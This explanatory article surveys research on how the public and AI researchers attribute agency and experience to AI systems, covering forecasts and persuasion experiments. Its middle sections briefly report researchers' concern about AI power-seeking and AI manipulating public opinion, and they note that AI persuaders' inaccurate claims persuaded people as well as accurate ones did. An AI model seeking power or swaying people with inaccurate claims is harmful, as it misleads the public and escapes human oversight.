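# How the public and AI researchers judge agency and experience in AI systems

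## What people are asked when they judge an AI system's mind

Mind attribution is the judgement that an entity has some mental capacity, such as a dog's capacity to feel pain or a chess program's capacity to plan ahead. Psychologists study how people make such judgements about humans, animals and machines, and survey researchers have recently put similar questions about AI systems to ordinary adults and AI researchers. The answers show what respondents think. Whether an AI system actually feels or intends anything is a separate question, on which scientists and philosophers disagree. In the central survey in this area, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 whether AI systems could have experiences of their own, how anyone would find out, and what people would then owe such systems.

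### Four questions about one campaign

Suppose a candidate for governor lets an AI system plan her campaign. The system decides which counties to spend money in, drafts the advertisements and moves the budget when the polls shift. We can ask at least four questions about the system.

- Can an AI system do this work, or will one be able to some day? The answer is a capacity judgement.
- Does the work require feeling? Someone who thinks that no AI system could match a skilled human strategist without subjective experience is making a requirement judgement.
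- Does this particular system have agency, or experience? Here the answer attributes some kind of mind to the system, or withholds it.
- If the campaign spreads a lie, should the system answer for it? And does anyone owe the system rights or protection?

In the central survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI system would need subjective experience to do each of 13 tasks as well as, or better than, a human skilled at it. The tasks included helping to run a political campaign, by devising and carrying out strategies to win votes and sway public opinion, and accumulating vast wealth through strategic financial decisions. Most respondents in both groups answered that neither of these tasks requires subjective experience. The question did not cover whether any AI system will ever manage the tasks, so the answers are not forecasts.

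A voter might think that AI will never run a campaign, because donors and local party officials will only deal with a human being. She might also think that planning a campaign requires no feeling. Her neighbour might think that persuasion requires real empathy and also expect AI systems to run campaigns within ten years. He must then also believe that some AI systems will have feelings within ten years, because if a task requires subjective experience, any system that does it as well as a skilled human has subjective experience. Anyone who thinks the task requires feeling and is sure that machines will never feel must conclude that machines will never do it as well as a skilled human. For people who think, as the voter does, that the task requires no feeling, a machine's success would not show whether it has feelings.

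Attributing a mind does not settle the practical questions either. Nearly everyone grants that dogs feel pain without being willing to let one allocate an advertising budget. Responsibility and rights also need not depend on feeling. As Dreksler and colleagues note, the law already gives some rights and protections to corporations and parts of the natural environment, which people do not generally think have subjective experience. Their own questions about rights and duties told respondents to assume they were confident that the AI system had subjective experience, so the answers do not directly show what people would want done about a campaign planner they believed felt nothing.

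### Agency, experience and subjective experience

Perceived agency is the capacity people see in an entity to plan, choose and act, whether or not it has that capacity. Perceived experience is the capacity they see in it to sense and to feel states such as pain, pleasure and fear. Autonomy is narrower than agency and means acting without step-by-step human direction. The campaign planner could be highly autonomous, choosing every message and airtime purchase, even if someone else gave it the goal of electing this candidate.

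Subjective experience is a philosophers' term. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, from its own point of view. Respondents to the central survey read that the term covers perceiving, such as seeing and hearing, and feeling, such as pleasure and pain. Dreksler and colleagues use it to define two other terms. Consciousness is the capacity for any subjective experience, and sentience is the capacity for subjective experience that feels good or bad. By these definitions, a machine that experienced colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious but not sentient.

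Word choice can change the answers considerably. AI researchers in the central survey gave a median probability of 70 percent that an AI system with subjective experience will exist in 2100. Their median for AI systems able to experience pain and suffering was 40 percent for the same year. Some gap is logical, since the systems that can suffer may be only some of those with subjective experience. The comparison is also rough, because 265 researchers answered the first question and 254 the second, and the question on suffering came late in the survey, under an introduction about managing risks.

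### The 2007 mind survey

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) introduced the division of perceived mind into agency and experience in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They write that researchers had until then generally assumed that people place minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. To test whether one scale was enough, they set up a website where visitors compared 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. Three were animals: a frog, a family dog and a wild chimpanzee. The others were a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot designed for social interaction.

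A respondent chose one of 18 mental capacities and compared the 13 characters on it two at a time, judging, for example, whether the girl was more or less able to feel pain than the chimpanzee. Each respondent compared all 78 pairs on a five-point scale that ran from "much more" for one character, through equality, to "much more" for the other. Some respondents chose one of six personal judgements instead of a capacity, such as which character they liked more. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people. Averaging the comparisons gave every character a score on every capacity.

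Factor analysis summarises such a table by finding columns that rise and fall together. If the characters that score high for fear also score high for hunger and pain, a single dimension can replace all three columns with little loss of information. The procedure finds a few dimensions that reproduce most of the pattern and gives each capacity a loading on each dimension, which is the correlation between the two. The researcher then chooses a name for each dimension based on the capacities that load most heavily on it.

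Two dimensions were enough. Gray, Gray and Wegner named one Experience and the other Agency, and Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, list the loadings:

| Capacity | Loading on Agency | Loading on Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control | .97 | .18 |
| Morality | .93 | .35 |
| Memory | .91 | .33 |
| Emotion recognition | .83 | .54 |
| Planning | .82 | .55 |
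| Communication | .74 | .66 |
| Thought | .73 | .68 |
| Consciousness | .69 | .71 |
| Pride | .69 | .71 |
| Personality | .68 | .72 |
| Embarrassment | .65 | .70 |
| Desire | .64 | .76 |
| Joy | .60 | .67 |
| Rage | .58 | .78 |
| Pleasure | .51 | .85 |
| Pain | .41 | .89 |
| Fear | .31 | .93 |
| Hunger | .15 | .97 |

The top seven capacities in the table fell under Agency, and the other eleven, from consciousness down to hunger, fell under Experience. By the paper's figures, Experience accounted for 88 percent of the variance in the ratings and Agency for 8 percent, with a stated total of 97 percent. The 88 percent comes from Experience's eigenvalue, which measures how many single capacities' worth of variance a dimension accounts for. That eigenvalue was 15.85, and dividing it by the 18 capacities in the table gives 0.88. Agency's eigenvalue was 1.46, not far above the customary cut-off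 of 1, below which a dimension accounts for less variance than a single capacity.

Those figures understate agency because they describe the two dimensions before the last step of the analysis, in which the researchers rotated the axes so that each capacity would lie as close as possible to one of them. After rotation, each dimension accounts for about 48 percent of the variance, calculated by squaring its loadings in the table and adding them up. The 88 percent reflects the fact that the characters differed mostly in how much mind they had overall, which is why the older single-scale view had seemed adequate. Other researchers have since proposed models with one, three or five dimensions, but the two-part scheme remains the usual one in studies of robots and AI.

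Adult humans scored high on both agency and experience, while God scored high on agency and low on experience. The robot, Kismet, also scored higher on agency than on experience, but had far less agency than God. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) places its agency between that of the young chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl, and its experience at about the level of the dead woman. Respondents saw only a photograph of Kismet and a short description, which said that it picks up social signals and responds with gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling, but didn't mention plans or goals. Kismet was also the only machine among the 13 characters, so its position is weak evidence about how people would see a campaign planner. The scores are relative, so respondents may have seen a little experience even in a character near the bottom of the experience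 scale.

The personal judgements linked the two dimensions to morality. When people judged which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death, their answers correlated strongly with agency (.82) and only weakly with experience (.22). Their answers about which character it would be more painful to harm correlated more with experience (.85) than with agency (.26). Gray and colleagues connected this to an old distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them. In the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007), Kurt Gray suggested that beliefs about abortion, torture and capital punishment rest on perceptions of the two dimensions, and he asked whether robots could ever have moral worth. The correlations run across only 13 characters, as different as a fetus and God,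 so they do not show that making a particular machine look more agentic would lead people to blame it more.

Republicans rated the robot as having somewhat less agency than Democrats did. The researchers tested 234 group differences and found 23 that were statistically significant, including this one. Chance alone would produce about 12.

The label "experience" in this research covers more than philosophers mean by subjective experience. It includes personality, which the survey defined as having traits that make a character unique. A campaign system with a recognisable style might count as having personality without feeling anything. Desire, pride and embarrassment mix feeling with thoughts about the future or about one's standing with others. The item closest to the philosophers' idea was consciousness, explained as being able to have experiences and be aware of things, and it loaded almost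 equally on the two dimensions (.71 and .69). A low score for perceived experience therefore does not straightforwardly mean that people think a system lacks subjective experience, and a high score for perceived agency may partly reflect perceived consciousness. The psychologists' list is narrower in one respect, because none of its 18 items concerned seeing or hearing, which the central survey's definition includes.

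### The public, AI researchers and experts on mind

"The public" means different people in different studies. The 2007 respondents were volunteers aged 12 to 75 who had followed links from psychology websites. Their average age was 30, and 64 percent were female. The central survey recruited US adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays research participants, and matched them to the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Ladak and colleagues also used Prolific and matched their 975 US participants on age, sex and ethnicity. Such matching makes a sample resemble the country only on the chosen traits. In the central survey, more than half of the public sample had at least a bachelor's degree, and about nine in ten had tried a generative AI tool.

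The experts in the central survey were AI researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five leading machine-learning and AI conferences or in one leading journal. Invitations reached 9,407 of them, and 6.2 percent took part. The emails revealed only that the topic was related to AI, which should have kept the survey from drawing mainly people with strong views on machine consciousness, but with such a low response rate the sample may still differ from the field. The sample leaned towards academics and young researchers: 78 percent worked or studied in academia, and 42 percent of those who gave an academic position were PhD students. Probably few respondents were building the most advanced commercial systems, and Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying the people who are.

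Researchers who publish on machine learning are well prepared to make capacity judgements because they know how developers train AI systems and where the systems tend to fail. A requirement judgement calls for a view on whether a certain kind of performance could exist without feeling, which is a question for philosophy of mind and the science of consciousness. Someone can fully understand a model's architecture without having a theory of what makes any physical system conscious. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may lack the theoretical frameworks of consciousness specialists and may use words for mental capacities differently from them.

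When asked whose expertise matters for determining whether an AI system has subjective experience, 78 percent of the public and 77 percent of AI researchers rated technical AI experts as very or extremely important. The figures were 73 and 75 percent for neuroscientists and psychologists, and 54 and 58 percent for philosophers who study consciousness. Forty-eight percent of the public and 34 percent of AI researchers gave the same rating to the AI system's own reports about its experience.

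Specialists on the mind also disagree. In a 2020 survey that Dreksler and colleagues summarise, 82 percent of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, but they were split on future systems, with 39 percent leaning towards the possibility and 27 percent against it. In a 2018–2019 survey of attendees at a consciousness conference, about two thirds thought that present or future machines could be conscious. Earlier studies had generally not asked specialists or anyone else which tasks a machine could not do well without subjective experience. There is therefore no established expert answer to compare with either group's view when AI researchers and the public disagree about the campaign planner.

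## Whether AI systems can run campaigns and make money

The central survey asked whether running a campaign or accumulating vast wealth requires subjective experience, not whether AI systems can do either. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run a separate series of surveys since 2016 in which AI researchers judge AI systems' capacities. Researchers have also begun to compare AI systems with skilled human persuaders in experiments, which provide further evidence about campaigning.

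### What AI researchers expect

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the predictions of 2,778 AI researchers who took their survey in October 2023. The respondents came from much the same population as the AI researchers in the central survey.

Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. Each respondent considered four tasks and gave three probabilities with dates for each, such as a 10 percent chance within five years, 50 percent within twelve and 90 percent within forty. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate their probability for every future year, then averaged the curves. The headline date for a task is the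 year in which the average reaches 50 percent. With two respondents, one giving a task a 90 percent chance by 2030 and the other 10 percent, the headline date would be 2030, even though neither put the chance at 50 percent.

None of the 39 tasks was planning a campaign or investing money. The nearest ones involve dealing with customers, or doing one narrow thing that can earn money:

- handling phone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more than they do
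- building a website from scratch that takes payments
- playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker
- writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list

The combined forecast gave 33 of the 39 tasks, including these four, at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The payment website was forecast to reach an even chance by 2028 at the latest. The other six tasks were mostly scientific, such as proving new theorems fit for a top journal, but they also included wiring a house. The four tasks above are all much smaller than running a business, which also requires deciding what to sell and finding buyers.

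A smaller group of respondents answered questions about whole occupations. Of the four jobs Grace and colleagues named, respondents expected retail sales to become fully automatable first, ahead of truck driving, surgery and AI research. Respondents also wrote in an occupation they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable. Management jobs were the fourth most common category, with 49 mentions. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common, with 91, perhaps because AI researchers see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's.

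The broadest question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues define as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2047. The tasks include planning a campaign, so anyone who accepts the forecast must give machines at least a 50% chance of planning one better and more cheaply than people by then. But the definition excludes any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror. The voter from the first section, who expects donors to insist on a human, could therefore accept the forecast and still expect every governor's campaign to have a human manager.

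### How much the answers depend on the question

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the chance of the milestone within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 17 years and the second group's in 34, even though both questions seem to ask for the same belief.

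A second pair of questions produced a much larger gap. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast the same for every occupation. The 2023 forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The two dates ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and that the question about occupations came after several questions on particular jobs. Thinking about a particular job, such as a surgeon's, may make full automation seem further off.

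The next edition shows the same pattern. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the forecast for every task had moved up to 2042, while the forecast for every occupation was 2098.

| Year of survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
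|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in both columns have moved earlier with each survey, but they are still 56 years apart. Both headings cover a campaign manager's job, so the same group can seem to expect an AI campaign manager by the 2040s or to doubt that there will be one this century, depending on which column one reads.

Some researchers think the relevant ability already exists. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had contributed to papers on AI. The Romanian technology site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reports that 22.3 percent thought artificial general intelligence exists now and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years. Cybernews defined the term as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at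 least as well as a well-trained human. Someone who believes such a system exists presumably believes that AI could help run a campaign today. This definition is less demanding than one that requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the sample is small. The answers also fit together awkwardly, since 52.4 percent said that reaching artificial general intelligence takes a fundamental breakthrough.

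### Seeking power and swaying opinion

Being able to do something for an owner is different from doing it unprompted. Grace and colleagues gave about 650 respondents a list of eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each one. The median answer was at least 50% for ten of the traits. It was lower only for "take actions to attain power", and respondents disagreed widely about that trait as well.

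The wording leaves it unclear whether the campaign planner from the first section would count as having this trait. The planner buys airtime on the candidate's instructions to help her win office, so it takes actions to attain power for her. Respondents who had in mind a system that gathers power for itself would not have counted it. The low median for this trait is therefore compatible with thinking that AI systems will be very good at winning elections for people.

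Other answers suggest that many researchers take that possibility seriously. When asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 79 percent said "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI systems manipulating large-scale trends in public opinion, and 71 percent said the same for AI worsening economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals. Grace and colleagues caution that a respondent may call a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and that the answers don't show which.

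### What the public expects

Polls of the public have mostly been about AI's effects, and the answers only partly show what people think AI can do. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024, which reused some questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics had put to the British public in 2023. Thirty-six percent of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of the researchers. Twenty-eight percent of the public thought the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 9 percent of the researchers.

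The 36 percent may still think AI can do a lot. A person who expects AI to take her job has a high opinion of its abilities but may see nothing positive in them. In a 2023 Gallup poll that Grace and colleagues cite, 75 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which implies they think AI can do at least some of the work employers now pay people for. The British public and the researchers also chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Of these, disinformation bears on campaigns, and people who fear it must think AI can produce falsehoods that others will believe.

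None of these questions mentioned planning a campaign or investing. A poll that did would also need to distinguish whether AI systems could do these things from whether they should. Someone may think an AI system could run a governor's campaign very effectively and want the law to forbid it for that reason. If a pollster asks only whether she would be comfortable with the idea, her "no" will be indistinguishable from that of someone who thinks the system would run the campaign badly.

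### AI systems against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence on campaign work covers only one part of it, persuading strangers in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion on 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. After the conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, participants rated the same position again. The persuasive effect is how many points higher agreement was than in the control group, adjusted for each participant's first rating.

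The researchers tried to give the human persuaders a fair chance. They ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, let them choose the ten positions, and paid them to research the issues. The best persuaders in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000.

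| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

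The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI system that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' effect rose by about one point, which could be chance. The last lead in the table comes from a comparison within the second experiment. The same comparison within the first experiment gave AI a lead of 6.0 points over the debaters, so coaching may have narrowed the gap but did not close it. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average.

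The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly linked to persuasion, and participants could barely tell them apart.

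This result is a problem for the neighbour from the first section, who thinks that persuasion requires real empathy. He would have to credit these systems with empathy or say that a 14-minute text chat is not the kind of persuasion he meant. The second answer has some merit. In the human conversations, stories, appeals to shared values and open questions worked no better than facts, but text may be a poor medium for them, since people can't see the other person listening as they can when a canvasser comes to the door.

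In the same experiments, participants rated the slower, terser AI systems as more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, although these systems were less persuasive. The ratings don't show whether the systems would pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human being. Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately did not ask participants to guess what they were talking to, because many took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

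### Why a conversation is not a campaign

In these experiments, people did most of a campaign team's work. The researchers chose the audience, paid its members about £12 an hour to take part, set the positions to be debated and instructed the AI systems to persuade by giving information, a strategy that earlier research had found effective. The AI systems wrote the messages, but they did not choose which counties to target, divide a budget or respond to an opponent's attack, all of which the governor's campaign planner would have to do.

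A large part of campaigning is holding people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in mass persuasion the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is, and that it is hard to get 14 minutes of sustained attention from people who aren't being paid. Voters may stop paying attention if they learn they are talking to a machine, although earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

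Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The experiments measured opinions about policies. A lasting shift of two points would matter in a close race if it carried over to votes, but Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect on people's choice of candidate still needs to be tested. They do cite earlier research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences.

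Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. This use shows that someone thinks the tool is worth paying for. To learn how many votes it moves, a campaign would have to leave some voters out at random and then compare the two groups' turnout or vote choice. If both candidates have the same system, their advantages may largely cancel out, in which case the company that supplies it gains influence whoever wins.

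### Raising money and getting rich

For their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers at £140 an hour from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group that had a conversation on a non-political topic, participants gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking with the AI model. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

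The AI system's threefold advantage over professionals is striking and matters for campaigns, which need donors as well as voters, but the sums were tiny. The AI system spoke with 1,528 people, so its conversations raised about £325 more than neutral chat would have. In its years of work for the charity, AppcoUK had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Participants in the experiment could give at most £1, from money the researchers had just given them. We don't know whether the AI system would keep its advantage if it asked strangers to give their own money.

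Asking for donations is a small part of getting rich. The wealth task in the central survey depends on strategic financial decisions, which neither Grace and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Selling is closer to the wealth task, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots persuaded people to make purchases. But in that research too, a person had already chosen the product and set up the shop.

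Luck can look like skill when an AI system trades or runs a business. If 1,000 systems pick investments at random and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them will beat it five years in a row. One system's success is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many others someone tried, and over what period. If a person supplies the starting capital, caps the losses and steps in when the system makes a foolish purchase, the profit is a joint result. A trader who does well with £10,000 may also be unable to repeat it with £10 billion, because her own orders would move the prices. A profitable month in a small account is therefore little evidence that an AI system could build vast wealth.

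### How far to trust researchers' forecasts

The direct evidence is partial, but O'Donovan and colleagues object to relying on AI researchers' predictions instead. They argue that the 2023 survey treated its respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking experts for probabilities conceals how uncertain and divided they are. Based on research in the sociology of technology, they expect people who work closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people at one remove. They mainly criticise the question about the probability of human extinction, but the objection applies equally to a predicted date for automating campaign work. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey series. When their own survey asked researchers in an open question what one thing worried them most, only 3 percent of the answers were about existential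 risk.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly, and that the large framing effects are a reason not to treat any single answer as accurate. But they argue that AI researchers are still among the people best placed to make an informed guess, because they know the technology and how it has developed, and that an average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. Katja Grace adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the methodology is.

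The charge of hiding disagreement seems to me only half right, since Grace and colleagues publish the spread of answers and describe the uncertainty as striking. It applies better to people who later repeat a headline date, because a year such as 2047 is easy to quote and they leave out the spread behind it.

Neither side has a clearly better sample. Grace and colleagues paid respondents $50 or the equivalent and heard from 15 percent of the people they contacted. O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing and report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but they surveyed a wider range of authors. People working in industry were under-represented among the 2023 respondents. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in the 2024 edition too, because those companies publish less than they used to.

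Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so enthusiasts or alarmists probably did not dominate the sample. It also means that most of the experts were giving an opinion on something they had not thought about at length.

Past changes in the forecasts are some further reason for caution. The date by which respondents gave even odds of machines doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey, and it moved earlier with each survey. Forecasters who fully used the evidence would not expect to keep revising in the same direction, although four surveys are too few to establish a pattern. But for 15 of the 18 individual tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 2023 respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had.

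AI researchers' forecasts deserve more weight when the obstacles to a task are technical, as they are for building a payment website, because researchers know those obstacles well. Planning a political campaign also requires winning over donors, complying with election law and judging what voters in a particular county will tolerate. Political consultants know more about those things than AI researchers do, but they may know little about what next year's AI systems will be able to do. A useful forecast about campaigns would need both kinds of knowledge.

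## How much agency and experience people see in AI systems

A person can expect an AI system to win elections within ten years and still see very little mind in it. To measure how much mind people see in the systems they know, Ladak and colleagues asked 975 US participants to rate AI systems on the same scales as people, animals and objects. Of the 26 entities in the study, 14 were AI systems, including the chatbots ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa, the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, several other robots and a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software. The other 12 included a plate, a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human.

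### Twenty-six entities on the same scales

Each participant saw 13 of the 26 entities, chosen at random, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. Participants rated how far each entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. The researchers averaged these two ratings to measure perceived agency. They measured perceived experience the same way, using one question about physical or emotional pain and one about physical or emotional pleasure. All answers were on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal").

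| | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of all 26 | Adult human, 93.7 | Adult human, 96.9 |
| Highest AI system | Cicero, 39.4 | Jennie, 16.9 |
| Lowest AI system | Jennie, 21.9 | Roomba, 4.9 |
| Lowest of all 26 | Rock, 4.0 | Plate, 3.6 |

Cicero is Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate with and deceive one another. Jennie is a robotic puppy meant to keep its owner company. Jennie ranked highest among the AI systems on experience and lowest on agency, so a machine that seems to feel does not necessarily seem able to plan. Ladak and colleagues suggest that Jennie's lifelike appearance and social purpose explain its experience score.

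Cicero, Sophia (a humanoid robot), the Tesla and AlphaZero (a chess and Go program) scored well above Siri, Alexa, Roomba and Jennie on agency. The three chatbots scored in between and did not differ reliably from one another. Most of the systems scored near the bottom of the experience scale, and ChatGPT's score was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. Even Jennie scored far below the ant, the lowest-scoring animal.

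According to Ladak and colleagues, people see low to moderate agency and little experience in AI systems. An earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues, which they summarise, found a similar pattern for eight AI systems, none of them a chatbot like ChatGPT. People rated each system as having more agency but less experience than a human fetus, and less agency than a frog. The arrival of chatbots like ChatGPT does not seem to have changed this pattern much.

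None of the 26 entities exactly matches the campaign planner from the first section, but two of the 14 AI systems resemble it. Cicero plans strategy and bargains with people, and AgentGPT breaks complex instructions into subtasks and carries them out. People rated both about as high in agency as a chicken, and they might well have rated the planner similarly.

### Less agency than an ant

All 14 AI systems scored at least half a standard deviation below the ant on agency. The questions must have measured something other than competence, because the descriptions said that AlphaZero plays chess better than the best human players and that ChatGPT answers questions on a wide range of topics, and an ant can do neither.

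Participants may have been thinking about whose goals the entity pursues. The description of each AI system named the company that designed it, while the ant's description said that it builds nests, finds food and defends its colony alongside other ants. Someone judging whether ChatGPT can "work towards goals" may decide that the goals belong to OpenAI or to the user, whereas no company gave the ant its goals.

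Half of the agency score comes from the question about self-control, which fits machines badly. Self-control usually means holding back an impulse, and a vacuum cleaner has no impulses. A participant who rated Cicero 80 for planning and 0 for self-control would give it an agency score of 40, almost exactly its average. Across the whole study, people who rated an entity highly on one of the two questions tended to rate it highly on the other. But the entities included adult humans and rocks, so this pattern would appear even if the two ratings often differed widely for AI systems.

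The ant also scored higher on agency than the chicken, which scored lowest of any animal. A chicken has a far larger brain, so participants were probably not ranking intelligence. The way ants work together may have impressed them.

Participants rated the corporation high in agency and low in experience, a more pronounced version of the pattern for AI systems. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may come to see AI systems more like corporations as the systems advance. This matters for the wealth task because corporations accumulate vast wealth, yet participants saw little capacity for pain or pleasure in them. But the comparison is limited because a corporation's plans come from employees and directors, who can feel pain and pleasure.

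Participants responded to short descriptions and pictures, and many did not know some of the systems. Someone who has watched an AI agent work through a long task may see more planning in it than someone who has read two sentences about it.

### Higher scores for language models

Other researchers have asked people about large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and found much higher scores on capacities related to agency. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in July and August 2024 to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten stood for "intelligence": attention, choosing, communication, considering, deciding, intelligence, knowing, memory, planning and reasoning. The other ten stood for experience and included fear, guilt, happiness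 and resentment. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues surveyed 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computer science in November 2024. Participants rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The capacities fell into three groups, which the researchers informally called cognitive, emotional and physiological.

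| Study | What people rated | Planning or thinking | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladak and colleagues | 14 AI systems, 0–100 | 22 to 39 | 5 to 17 |
| Colombatto and colleagues | ChatGPT, 1–100 | 59 | 12 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language models, 1–7 | 4.6 | 1.8 (emotional), 1.1 (physiological) |

A score of 4.6 on a seven-point scale is 60 percent of the way from the bottom to the top, and the emotional score is about 12 percent of the way up. The two studies of language models therefore agree closely. The 26-entity study found similarly low scores for feeling but much lower scores for agency.

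All three studies recruited US adults through Prolific, so the gap is more likely to come from the questions than from the kind of participant. People who use a chatbot see it communicate and apparently remember what they said a minute ago, which both count towards the score of 59, but they do not see it resist temptation. Participants in the 26-entity study also rated ChatGPT alongside humans and animals, while those in the other two studies rated only the language model. A score of 60 may seem too high to someone who has just given a toddler 40.

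### Two dimensions, three or five

Psychologists disagree about how many dimensions people use when they think about minds, and the disagreement affects what a score for "agency" means. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) proposed three dimensions, body, heart and mind, instead of the 2007 survey's two. Body covers physiological sensations such as hunger, heart covers social emotions such as pride, and mind covers taking in and using information, as in remembering. Malle (2019) proposed as many as five dimensions, separating self-control and moral judgement from abilities such as perceiving and communicating. Under the 2007 survey's scheme, all of these would fall under agency or be split between the two dimensions.

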